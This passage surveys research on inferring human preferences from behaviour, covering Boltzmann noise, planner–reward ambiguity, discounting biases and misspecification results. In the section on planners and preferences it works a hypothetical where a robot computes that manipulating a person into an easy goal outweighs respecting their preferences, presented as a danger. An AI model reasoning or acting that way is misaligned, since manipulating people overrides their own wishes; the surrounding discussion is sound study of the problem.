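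In a study with seven people, fitting β improved what the robot learned from demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons, which the participants answered almost perfectly. Fitting β helped most when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to request. The researchers had deliberately made demonstrations difficult by making the controls prone to slip, which produces errors much like the random ones β describes.

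## What can be inferred when the human model may be wrong

Ghosal and colleagues could estimate β because they told people what reward to aim for. An assistant usually can't calibrate β this way, because it is still trying to learn the reward.

Suppose someone picks tea over coffee 80% of the time. The odds are 4 to 1 and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, so under the Boltzmann rule β times the difference in value must equal 1.39. Many combinations give that product:

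| Assumed β | Inferred preference |
|---|---|
| 1 | Tea is better by 1.39 |
| 2 | Tea is better by 0.69 |
| −1 | Coffee is better by 1.39 |

All three rows predict the same choices between tea and coffee, so the robot can't tell them apart by watching longer. The first two differ only in scale. The third describes someone who tends to pick the drink they like less. Researchers exclude it by defining β as never negative, so even the inferred direction of the preference depends partly on an assumption.

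Observing other choices helps only if we make assumptions about them too. Suppose the same person picks up a dollar coin from the pavement 88% of the time, so β times the coin's value is 2. If the coin is worth 1 to them, and β is the same for coins and drinks, then β = 2 and tea is better by 0.69. But β = −2 fits equally well if they would rather not have the dollar. We rule that out because we already believe people like money.

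### Planners and preferences

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) extends this problem to every possible human model. It defines a *planner* as whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. To learn what someone wants, a robot has to split their behaviour into a planner and a reward function. The paper assumes that the robot already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation can't help.

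The first premise is that many combinations of planner and reward function fit the same behaviour. A one-line proof shows that, for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

This can lead a robot assistant to choose badly. Suppose one of two drinks is worth 1 to the person and the other −1, and the robot can't tell which is which. If it always serves the same drink, it may lose 2 compared with serving the right one. If it tosses a coin, it loses 1 on average, whichever drink is right. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show more generally that, whatever the robot does, its loss under some reward function is at least half of the worst possible loss.

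Scientists also face many theories that fit the same data, and they often prefer the simplest. The second premise is that this doesn't help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. A program for any split that fits can generate the behaviour by applying the planner to the reward function, so no split can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Three absurd splits come close to this limit, because they need little more than a copy of the behaviour:

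| Planner | Reward function | What the smoker would want |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and always produces this behaviour | 0 for everything | Nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Every cigarette they smoke |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | To avoid everything they do |

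Every split, including the true one, also has a counterpart that negates the reward function and pairs it with a planner that negates whatever reward function it is given. The two negations cancel, so the behaviour is the same, and the program is only a couple of minus signs longer.

The third premise is that the split we would consider reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones. A reasonable split has to specify how large each bias is. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgments about what counts as a bias also vary between cultures and individuals, and some people change their minds when a researcher argues with them. A reasonable split therefore contains information that isn't in the behaviour.

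If all three premises hold, a robot that looks for the simplest explanation will settle on an absurd one. The first premise is proved. The second depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which a single letter stands for the reasonable split, but it holds in any language that can briefly express operations such as "take the largest" and "reverse the sign". Armstrong and Mindermann offer the third only as a conjecture.

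The mirror image is a problem even without the third premise. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of program length halves a hypothesis's probability, so a ten-bit difference would favour one split over its mirror image by about a thousand to one. But the shorter program need not be the true one, because a program can describe someone who minimizes costs about as briefly as someone who maximizes rewards.

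Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann show that absurd splits remain among the simplest even if running time counts as well as length. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three in the table but allow others that divide the complexity more evenly.

The ambiguity is more dangerous when a robot can influence the person. Suppose it could manipulate someone into pursuing an easy goal, and it assigns a 1% probability to the hypothesis that they would then truly want that goal. Respecting their ordinary preferences is worth 10. Manipulating them is worth 1,000 if the hypothesis is true and 5 if it isn't. The expected value of manipulation is 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 5 = 14.95, which is more than 10, so the robot manipulates them. Milli and colleagues had argued that a robot shouldn't always obey an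 irrational human, and Armstrong and Mindermann present this as the darker side of that argument.

### Assumptions that could settle it

People judge each other's preferences all the time, and they often agree. Since the theorem applies to people too, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. They call these *normative assumptions* and propose giving robots a small set of them, such as "people like money."

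The Boltzmann rule with a positive β is also a normative assumption. It excludes the mirror image and all three absurd planners, but Armstrong and Mindermann consider it too strong because it leaves no room for bias. They hope that an assumption between noisy rationality and simplicity will be enough. One approach they find promising starts from noisy rationality and adjusts the human model to fit the data.

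Asking the person doesn't avoid the problem, because an answer is also behaviour, which the robot needs a human model to interpret. If a smoker says "I wish I could quit" and the robot believes them, it has assumed that the remark reveals more about their preferences than their smoking does. That assumption is probably right, but the robot didn't learn it by observing the smoker.

Another possibility is to look at how someone reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, a poker player with a strong hand has to call or fold against Bob, who is acting very confidently. The player calls, which is consistent with two opposite goals. They may want to win money and have calculated from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker, or they may want to flatter Bob by losing and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is stronger.

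If we could read the player's decision procedure, we could tell the two versions apart. One version estimates the chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The other estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below 50%. But this works only if we know what each part of the procedure represents, which is easy to tell in a program with descriptive variable names and much harder in a brain.

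### Knowledge, plans and temptation

In a 2017 post, Steinhardt and Evans list three things a robot may misunderstand about a person: their abilities, knowledge, and plans. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a robot that assumes they knew it was closed may conclude that they enjoy walking. If someone keeps forgetting their password, the robot may conclude that they like resetting passwords.

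Long plans are hard to infer because there can be so little evidence for them. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A robot that infers they enjoy boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A robot that correctly infers the goal could predict all 100, but if it gets two details of the plan wrong, it predicts only 98 and is less accurate than the robot that misunderstood the person. The misunderstanding shows when a shortcut to the goal appears, because the first robot predicts that the person will carry on with the boring task.

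Procrastination is even harder to explain with the Boltzmann model. Say someone has nine days to write a tedious paper. A perfectly rational person would write it on the first day or not at all, since waiting gains nothing. Many people who care about a paper leave it until the last day. *Hyperbolic discounting* can explain this. It divides the value of anything d days away by 1 + kd, so a short delay matters most when the alternative is immediate.

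Suppose k = 1, writing costs 1, and the reward is worth 2.5 and arrives a day later. Writing today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25. Seen from today, writing tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33. Writing tomorrow therefore looks better than writing today, every day until the deadline, when the only alternative is not writing the paper at all.

Steinhardt and Evans ran IRL on a simulated nine-day record of this kind. After six days, a robot that assumed noisy rationality, with an unknown noise level, was very confident that the person didn't care about the paper. When the person finished it on the last day, the robot's estimate returned roughly to its starting point, because the robot now attributed the whole record to noise. A robot that also allowed for hyperbolic discounting never became confident that the person didn't care.

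Evans and colleagues had built such a learner in 2015. Their simulated agents still choose by the Boltzmann rule, but they may discount hyperbolically and have false beliefs. A *naive* agent doesn't realize that its preferences will change, while a *sophisticated* one does. Suppose both want to eat at a vegetarian café, and the shortest route passes a donut shop. The naive agent takes that route and stops for a donut, while the sophisticated agent takes a longer route to avoid the temptation.

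The learner infers the agent's preferences, beliefs, discounting and noise level together. In one test, it observed an agent eat donuts twice and reach the café once, by the long route. A learner without hyperbolic discounting inferred that the agent preferred donuts. The full learner gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café, and 54% of 50 human judges agreed. This is weak support because the margin of error was seven percentage points. Agreement also can't show that the learner was right if the judges share a mistaken assumption.

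Even with these biases in the model, several explanations often remain. An agent on the long route might be avoiding donuts, or heading for a noodle shop on that route without knowing it has closed. The learner can assign probability to both explanations, but only because the researchers included both biases in advance.

Steinhardt and Evans doubt that better prediction would be enough to show what people value. Their example is Bob, a smoker who would continue even if a fully effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks. The hypothesis that Bob values smoking predicts his behavior in a wide range of situations, but people may still reject it because of what they know about addiction. Steinhardt and Evans discuss giving more weight to choices that people make after reflection, advice or a trial period. This is another normative assumption, though a plausible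 one, and they say it remains difficult to turn into a safe and practical algorithm.

### Which mistakes the Boltzmann model tolerates

No list of biases will be complete, so it matters which errors in a human model do harm. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, first posted in 2022, worked this out for three standard models. They treat a human model as a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. Let f be the model that the robot assumes and g the way the person really behaves. The person has the true reward R\*, so the robot observes the policy g(R\*). With unlimited data, it learns some reward R that would produce the same policy under its own model:

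f(R) = g(R\*)

The assumed model f is *robust* to g if every reward R that the robot could learn by assuming f, when the person actually behaves according to g, is equivalent to the true reward R\*. Skalse and Abate also require that the robot learn a reward equivalent to R\* when f is correct, and that the person never behave in a way that is impossible under f.

They use two standards of equivalence. Under the weaker one, the learned reward and the true reward must have the same optimal policies. Under the stronger one, they must rank all policies in the same order. This table shows what each model tolerates:

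| Model the robot assumes | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
| Maximal causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |
| Boltzmann | Any behaviour in which every action is possible and the best actions are the most likely | A wrong β |

Suppose tea is worth 3 to someone, coffee 2 and water 0. They choose tea 50% of the time, water 40% and coffee 10%, because they often reach for the water jug out of habit. This isn't Boltzmann behaviour for any β. A robot that assumes β = 1 will conclude that water is better than coffee by ln 4, or 1.39, when it is really worse by 2. The robot will still correctly bring tea, but if the tea runs out, it will bring water even though coffee is worth more to the person.

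The smoker deviates from the Boltzmann model in a way that leads the robot to learn the wrong optimal policy, because smoking is the smoker's most likely action but not the best one.

The optimality model leaves no room for mistakes because every observed action is assumed to be one of the best available. From the same record of drinks, an observer using this model would infer that tea, coffee and water are equally good. Any suboptimal action leads to an error of this kind.

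The maximal causal entropy model assumes that people maximize reward plus a bonus for keeping their actions random. Without chance events or discounting, it matches the path-level model that Ziebart and colleagues used for taxi drivers. In the earlier example of three equally good routes, an action-level Boltzmann driver takes the third route twice as often as each of the two that share a first road. A robot that assumes maximal causal entropy, with a weight of 1 on the bonus, would wrongly conclude that the third route is better by ln 2, or 0.69. It would make this error even though the driver's best actions are always the most likely, and assuming the Boltzmann model would have avoided it.

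The Boltzmann model can be more robust than its rivals and still easily produce wrong inferences. It assigns some probability to worse choices, so those choices do no harm as long as people still choose the best option most often. But systematic errors often make a worse option the most frequent choice. The procrastinator, for example, wrongly waits on eight days out of nine.

In the off-switch game and in Ghosal and colleagues' results, β did affect what the robot did. This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's finding that a wrong β can be tolerated, because they consider unlimited data from one kind of behaviour. Their theorem also covers only positive values of β, so it doesn't apply to the third row of the tea table.

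*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) argues that many other models should tolerate an error like a wrong β. Suppose a model is continuous, meaning that small changes in reward cause only small changes in behaviour, and that multiplying all rewards by a positive number never affects behaviour. We could then shrink any reward function towards zero without changing behaviour, so every reward function would lead to the same behaviour as having no preferences at all. A useful continuous model therefore has to respond to the size of the rewards, and an error that amounts to rescaling them will usually do no harm.

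### Small errors with large effects

The 2023 theorems classify two reward functions only as equivalent or not, so they do not show whether a slightly wrong human model leads to a slightly wrong reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the error in the reward as a distance from 0 to 1. A distance of 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies identically, 1 means they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 means they are almost unrelated. An earlier analysis by Joey Hong and colleagues used the numerical distance between rewards, which can be small even when the rankings are opposite.

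On this scale, any error in a positive β still does no harm. But if the robot's discount factor γ is even slightly wrong, no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible in any environment where actions make a difference.

Adding a loan to a reward function shows how a small error in the discount factor γ can change a robot's choice of action. Suppose a person's discount factor is 0.91, and one action gives them an extra 910 now but takes away 1,000 a step later. To them the loan is worth 910 − 0.91 × 1,000 = 0, so they behave as they would without it. Under a discount factor of 0.9, the same loan is worth 910 − 900 = 10, which is more than enough to outweigh a preference for fresh coffee. A robot that uses 0.9 can't tell from the person's behaviour whether their reward includes the loan, but the action it considers best depends on whether it does. A larger loan would have the same effect with an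 even smaller error in γ.

A similar problem arises if the robot is wrong about the effects of actions. Skalse and Abate give the example of a grid with a slippery surface, which we can picture as ice. When a person steps to the right, they are equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each of these moves, and another gives −1 for moving straight and 2 for each diagonal. A step to the right is worth 1 on average under both, so the robot can't tell them apart by watching the person. But a robot with good grip always moves straight, so its own step to the right earns 1 under the first reward function and −1 under the second.

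The 2023 paper proves that no standard model of the person, even an exactly correct one, can guarantee that a learned reward will lead to the right policy in every environment that works differently from the one where it was learned. This is discouraging for a household robot, whose actions rarely have the same effects as the person's.

A small change in behaviour can also reverse the inferred preference. At β = 1, someone who picks tea 50.1% of the time prefers it by 0.004, and someone who picks it 49.9% of the time prefers coffee by the same amount. A nearly indifferent person loses little by getting the wrong drink, but Skalse and Abate show that requiring reward functions to have a minimum size doesn't remove the problem. Loans like the one above can make a reward function numerically large while the part that affects choices remains tiny.

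These are all worst-case results, in which a single pair of reward functions is enough to defeat a guarantee. Few people want anything like a loan of 910 or a bonus for slipping diagonally, and a prior that favoured simple rewards would make both very unlikely. Skalse and Abate give a case where restricting the possible rewards works. If the true reward is known to come from a single transition, a wrong discount factor may do no harm. But such a restriction could exclude what the person really wants. The theorems prove that behaviour alone can't provide the guarantee, but they don't show how often a robot with a sensible prior would go wrong.

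### A known bias can still hide a preference

Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that giving the robot a correct model of the human's bias may not be enough to solve the problems these results raise. They consider people who don't discount future rewards by a constant factor at each step, including hyperbolic discounters.

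In one example, a person decides whether to join a gym. Buying a membership has a utility of −1, exercising has a utility of −16, and the benefit afterwards has a utility of 30. With hyperbolic discounting and k = 1, the whole plan is initially worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it looks better than going home, which is worth 0. After the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better.

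"Optimal" has one natural meaning under constant discounting, but at least three when discounting is not constant. A *resolute* person buys a gym membership and exercises as planned. A *naive* person buys one but then goes home instead of exercising, and a *sophisticated* person foresees this and never buys one. Skalse and Abate define a Boltzmann model for each by putting the corresponding Q-values into the usual formula, but they leave open which fits people best.

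In nearly every environment, these models provably leave the reward too ambiguous to work out the right policy under a constant discount factor, unless that factor matches the person's discounting over the first step. This is true even if the robot knows exactly how the person discounts and has unlimited data.

The gym shows what this could mean for an assistant. Compare two naive people, one who wants to be fit and one who just likes having a membership:

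| | Wants to be fit | Likes having a membership |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for buying | −1 | 1 |
| Reward for exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Benefit afterwards | 30 | 0 |
| Value of buying, seen from the start | 1 | 1 |
| Value of exercising, once a member | −1 | −1 |
| Undiscounted total if they buy and exercise | 13 | 0 |
| Undiscounted total if they buy and go home | −1 | 1 |

Going home is worth 0 to both people at each decision, so they make the same choices with the same probabilities, whatever β is. A robot that aims for the best undiscounted total should encourage the first person to exercise and leave the second alone, but it can't tell from their behavior in this environment which person is which.

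A robot could tell the two people apart if it saw them make a different choice enough times. Suppose the gym also offers a membership that commits the buyer to exercising. At the start, the first person values it at 1, the same as the ordinary membership, and the second values it at 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. With β = 1 and only the two memberships to choose from, the first person picks the ordinary one half the time and the second picks it 62% of the time. Skalse and Abate cite work by Haoyang Cao and colleagues on reducing ambiguity by combining evidence from several environments, although that work assumes constant discounting. New environments would not rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's mirror image, because a person with reversed preferences and a reversed planner makes the same choices in every environment.

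## Experiments on reward inference from biased humans

To check whether a robot has inferred someone's preferences correctly, an experimenter needs to know what those preferences are. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) points out that the experimenter could only have learned them from the person's behaviour or answers, by assuming some human model. Some researchers avoid this problem by simulating people and choosing the rewards themselves. Others teach volunteers a scoring system and assume that the volunteers then want a high score.

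### Eight simulated biases

Chan and colleagues simulated people. A rational planner gives each state a value, which is the reward of the best action plus the discounted value of what follows, averaged over chance. The researchers changed one part of this calculation at a time:

| Bias | What the simulated person does |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann noise | Picks better actions exponentially more often, instead of always picking the best |
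| Illusion of control | Misjudges how much likelier some outcomes are than others |
| Optimism or pessimism | Overestimates the chance of good outcomes, or of bad ones |
| Prospect bias | Responds less and less to larger gains and losses, and weighs losses differently from gains |
| Extremal | Cares about the best moment instead of the total |
| Myopic discounting | Uses too low a discount factor |
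| Myopic planning | Ignores everything beyond a fixed number of steps |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Discounts steeply at first and more gently later |

The main test used 20 random MDPs, each with ten states and two actions. Three states gave a reward, with four possible values each, so there were 64 possible reward functions. The robot watched 3, 15 or 30 actions and updated its belief by Bayes' rule. Its score was the *log loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function, so lower is better. If all 64 start out equally likely, a robot that ignores the evidence scores 4.16.

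The robot initially knew the exact type and strength of the person's bias. After 30 actions, every bias except prospect bias had at least one setting at which the robot learned more than it did from a perfectly rational person. Optimism helped most, followed by illusion of control and then Boltzmann noise with β = 10. The best setting for illusion of control was the opposite of that illusion, making people treat likely and unlikely outcomes as almost equally likely. Many other settings made inference worse.

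A driving simulation shows why it can. The driver wants to merge between two slower cars while keeping up speed, and the robot considers four possible rewards, which differ in how much the driver cares about speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way whatever the reward, but one who plans only three or five steps ahead goes off the road to overtake if they care enough about speed.

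| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Equivalent probability of the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

The robot had four rewards to choose from and so started at 25%, which means it learned almost nothing from the most sensible driver. The other two drivers were dangerous, but the robot learned more from them. Their scores are almost exactly what we would expect if the three-step driver left the road under two of the four rewards and the five-step driver under one.

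### What the default costs

The robot then assumed a Boltzmann human with β = 10, whatever the real bias was. Its reward inference was far worse than when it knew the bias, both in the random MDPs and in the driving simulation. In some cases the robot would have done better to ignore the evidence and keep its prior.

Evidence can be worse than none because log loss penalizes confident mistakes. A robot with four equally likely hypotheses has a log loss of 1.39 if it learns nothing, but 4.6 if it misreads the evidence and assigns the true hypothesis a probability of 1%.

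Chan and colleagues give the example of a short-sighted person in a grid, with one reward near the bottom and another further away at the top. Someone who plans at most four steps ahead doesn't consider the top reward and walks to the bottom. A robot that assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational concludes that the bottom reward is not much smaller than the top one, because a Boltzmann human wouldn't take that path otherwise.

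As an illustration, suppose the reward is 1 at the bottom and 4 at the top, and the risk of falling into a hole on the way to the top lowers its value by 0.5. The robot compares this true hypothesis with a false one in which both rewards are 1 and the risk is the same. At β = 10, a Boltzmann human would walk to the bottom about once in 70 billion times under the true hypothesis and 99.3% of the time under the false one. Observing a single walk to the bottom therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the false hypothesis by about 70 billion. A robot that knew about the human's short horizon would learn nothing about the top reward from this walk, because the human would have gone to the bottom anyway.

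Some of this damage comes from the high β. At β = 1 the same walk shifts the odds by only about 8 to 1, although twelve such walks do as much harm as one at β = 10. Chan and colleagues kept β fixed, while Ghosal and colleagues found that fitting it helped with simulated people who gave too little weight to the future. So the experiment measures the damage done by one high default value of β, and a fitted value might have done less.

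In many cases, a robot that knew the type of the person's bias beat the Boltzmann default even when it had the strength wrong. A robot that assumed a low discount factor when the person planned a fixed number of steps also beat the default, and so did one that made the opposite mistake. But each simulated person had a single bias from a known list, whereas real people have several at once, and psychologists may not have discovered them all.

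### Small errors in the human model

The default model was badly wrong about most of these simulated people. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask whether a nearly correct human model leads to a nearly correct reward. Their robot picks the single reward function that makes the observed actions most probable. They measure the human model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the model gives every action its true probability and grows as its predictions get worse, and the reward's error by the squared distance between the inferred parameters and the true ones.

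A worst-case theorem applies when actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts and for whom the demonstrated actions are the most likely ones. Yet the robot's estimate of that person's reward is wrong by more than half the largest possible squared error.

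In an example from Hong and colleagues, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. A parameter θ near 0 means they prefer low numbers, and a θ near 1 means they prefer high ones. The robot sees the person pick 1 once and infers that θ is near 1. In fact θ is near 0, but people with such a low θ are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a number in a tiny interval around 1. If the interval is a trillionth wide, they still pick a number in it less than once in a thousand choices, so the model predicts their choices almost perfectly. Hong and colleagues consider such a failure unlikely in practice, because the model has to be wrong about exactly the choices the person demonstrates.

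They also prove a reassuring result under two conditions. The data must single out one reward function, and the person's behaviour and the model must both be *strongly log-concave*. This means that if we plot the logarithm of an action's probability against the reward parameter, the curve always bends downwards by at least some amount c. Roughly, an action that has become less attractive as the parameter rises can't become more attractive again. Then:

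average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average KL divergence

Suppose a person's reward for tea is 1 higher than for coffee, and the robot assumes β = 1. Under that assumption, the person would pick tea 73% of the time, but they actually pick it 80% of the time, which gives a KL divergence of 0.013. The robot infers a reward difference of ln 4, or about 1.39, so its squared error is 0.15. If the robot considers only differences between −2 and 2, c is about 0.105 and the theorem limits the squared error to 0.24.

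The log-concavity condition can fail in ordinary tasks. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which moving up is best when the parameter is low or high, but not when it is in between.

A proportional bound may still allow a large error. For a person with the wrong discount factor, the KL divergence is provably at most proportional to the error in γ. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the formula for this bound gives a limit of 500, although guessing uniformly among the five actions never gives a divergence above 1.6.

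Skalse and Abate later found that a slightly wrong γ rules out any useful guarantee. Their result relies on changes to the reward, like the loan, that leave behaviour the same. Hong and colleagues exclude such changes by assuming that the data determine a single reward function, so the two results are consistent.

Their experiments avoided the ambiguity by leaving only one number to infer. In three grid worlds, that number was the value of a goal that simulated people could reach only by passing lava, with a less valuable stopping place on the way. These people either underestimated the chance of slipping or discounted the future too heavily. In the video game Lunar Lander, the number was the position of the landing pad, and simulated pilots either misjudged the power of their engines or were still learning to fly. In all the tests, small errors in the human model led to small errors in the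 inferred reward.

Hong and colleagues then collected Lunar Lander flights from ten people, who tended to allow too little for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a policy to imitate the pooled flights and treated it as the true human. The robot's model of the human began as a near-optimal pilot, and the error in the inferred position fell as they mixed in more of the imitation policy. This is useful evidence that a better model of real behaviour gives a better inferred reward, but the improved models included part of the same policy that was treated as the true human, and that single policy represented all ten people.

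*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers people who behave like a noisily rational person with a slightly different reward. The robot learns that slightly different reward instead of the true one, no matter how many demonstrations it gets.

### What people compare

In robotics, people often compare two short clips of behaviour instead of demonstrating a task. The usual model of these comparisons applies the logistic rule to the sum of the rewards in each clip. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) kept the logistic rule but questioned whether the sum of rewards was the right input.

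Suppose a delivery van is four steps from its destination, each step gives a reward of −1, and arriving gives a reward of 50. One clip shows the van driving two steps towards the destination, and the other shows it driving two steps away. Each clip has a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will choose each one half the time, though most of us would surely choose the first.

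Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by *regret*, or how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have certain outcomes, this is:

regret = value of the starting position − (rewards in the clip + value of the final position)

The van starts in a position worth 50 − 4 = 46. The first clip ends in a position worth 48, so its regret is 46 − (−2 + 48) = 0. The second ends in a position worth 44, so its regret is 4. With β = 1, the logistic rule now predicts that people will choose the first clip 98% of the time.

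"Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions" tested two models of how people choose between examples of behavior, one based on summed reward and the other on regret. It used 1,812 preferences from 50 online participants who had learned the rules and rewards of a delivery game. The summed-reward model had a log loss of 0.62, which corresponds to giving people's actual answers a probability of about 54%. The regret model had a log loss of 0.57 (about 57%), and guessing would have scored 0.69 (50%). The regret model was better, but neither predicted individual answers well, partly because participants could say they had no preference.

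Using the wrong quantity can reverse what an agent learns to do. If we add 2 to the reward for every step, the reward for driving changes from −1 to 1 per step. Two clips of equal length gain the same amount, so under the summed-reward model, people's choices between them can't reveal the change. But the van now gets the most reward by driving around for ever. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited preferences based on regret always identify a reward function with the right optimal behaviour, while preferences based on summed reward may not.

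One of their proofs gives another case where noise helps reward inference. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0, and a gamble is equally likely to win some amount or lose 10. Someone who ranks the outcomes perfectly puts winning first, safety second and losing last whether the win is 9 or 11, but the gamble is worth taking only if the win is 11. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, and makes them less often when the difference in reward is larger, the frequency of their mistakes reveals the size of the win.

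Knox and colleagues learned rewards from the human data using two models of preference, one based on regret and one on summed reward. With about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the summed-reward model. With 180 or more, both always did. But the researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the summed-reward model, which did worse than random driving without them.

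*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens if people judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by summed reward. In the van example, the learner would give each step towards the destination a reward of 0 and each step away a reward of −2. These rewards would guide the van there well, but they describe the best route and not the reasons for it. If the destination moved, they would still lead the van to the old one.

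In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips in an interface that showed each clip's total reward, which they could use when they couldn't decide. In some comparisons, most of them still preferred the clip with the lower total, because a movement can score well but look clumsy.

### Changing the person instead of the model

Chan and colleagues suggested that people might learn to behave in ways a robot can interpret more easily. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested a similar idea in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), using randomized experiments with the delivery game. They wanted to change how people expressed their preferences without changing the preferences themselves.

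In one experiment, 124 people compared clips. Some saw each clip's summed reward, some saw its regret, and a control group saw neither. Both kinds of information moved people's choices significantly closer to the corresponding model, although nobody told them to use it. A real system couldn't show these numbers, because it doesn't know the true reward. The researchers therefore trained other participants to work out one of the two quantities, with ten people in each group. For both models, this training also moved people's choices closer to the model.

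Learning the reward from these choices was less successful. Training people to use regret produced better reward functions than the control group's choices did, but training them to use summed reward produced comparatively poor ones. Choices that fit a model more closely can therefore be less informative about the reward, as Knox and colleagues' proofs about summed reward would lead us to expect.

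Training people to judge clips by summed reward in the delivery game also influenced how they judged clips from a different game, but training them to judge by regret did not. The researchers suspect that the group trained on regret was tired. Changing only the wording of the question had significant effects for some preference models in some settings.

These results suggest that β and the quantity people maximize depend on what people see on the screen and what they are asked, as well as on the person. An RLHF company can design its questions with this in mind, but a household robot mostly has to interpret things people do for their own reasons.

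### Crossing roads and overtaking cars

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, tested the standard assumption on real-time behaviour. Fifty-two people guided a pedestrian across a road, and 47 drove a car along a motorway, both in simulators. The standard method assumes that people consider all future rewards and then choose by the exponential rule. The alternative assumes that people look only a limited number of steps ahead, and that this number changes with the situation. This table shows how often each method's most likely action was what the person did, in episodes the researchers had held back from training:

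| Method | Crossing the road | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Standard assumption | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Variable foresight | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Imitation, with no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

The standard method had a log loss of 15.7 on the crossing and 4.4 on the motorway, both worse than the 1.6 from guessing evenly among the five actions. It must have assigned almost no probability to some of the actions people took. The variable method scored 1.58 and 1.51. This resembles Chan and colleagues' result, but with real people, and with predicted actions rather than inferred rewards. However, the training algorithm may have made the standard policy too confident.

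The two methods' inferred rewards differed much less than their predictions. The rewards had a correlation of about 0.75 for the crossing and 0.86 for driving, not far below the correlation between repeated runs of the same method. Laidlaw and Dragan had argued that if the Boltzmann model can't explain behaviour when the reward is known, it can't recover the correct reward from behaviour. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that it may still recover much the same reward as a better model does, although this agreement doesn't show that either reward is correct.

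### Feedback that varies

In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, a position paper with no experiments, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) describe human feedback as personal, contextual and dynamic, and argue that the usual models leave out too much. A conscientious person may judge a robot differently from a careless one, and a novice who can't demonstrate a task may still be able to evaluate it. A doctor may check an AI system's advice more carefully than someone using a phone assistant would. People also get tired, lose interest and learn from the system they are teaching.

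Much of this is compatible with the exponential formula if β can vary between people, settings and times. It is therefore a stronger argument against a fixed β than against the Boltzmann rule. The paper's other criticism, that researchers assume human feedback is unbiased, is more fundamental because changing β can't account for systematic errors.

Lindner and El-Assady recommend that systems choose the type of feedback to suit each user, estimate how far to trust that user's answers, and give explanations that help people answer well. A system should also remain uncertain enough to detect changes in a person's behaviour. They call for work with psychologists and other social scientists to find out which personal and situational factors matter and can be measured.

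They also want better simulations, and criticize B-Pref, a benchmark with simulated human mistakes, because its designers did not base it on research into cognitive biases or on human data. The same problem affects later work, including the 2025 experiments by Metz and colleagues, who generated noise from a model of human rationality and encouraged studies with people to find realistic values.

### Good enough for narrow tasks

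The best argument for using the Boltzmann model by default is that simple human models make learning more tractable. Lindner and El-Assady criticize the default but accept this point, and they acknowledge that realistic models will probably make learning harder. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites their criticism but also describes the Boltzmann model as widely used and useful.

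Some evidence from humans supports this defence. In Knox and colleagues' delivery-van task, modelling preferences with the wrong quantity worked well enough given enough comparisons. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated the movements of a simulated arm, and agents trained on their ratings did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ratings. People often gave different ratings to movements with similar scores, so the method tolerated a good deal of inconsistency. But it learned from ratings with a ranking loss, so the result supports the view that human noise can be manageable more than it supports the Boltzmann rule.

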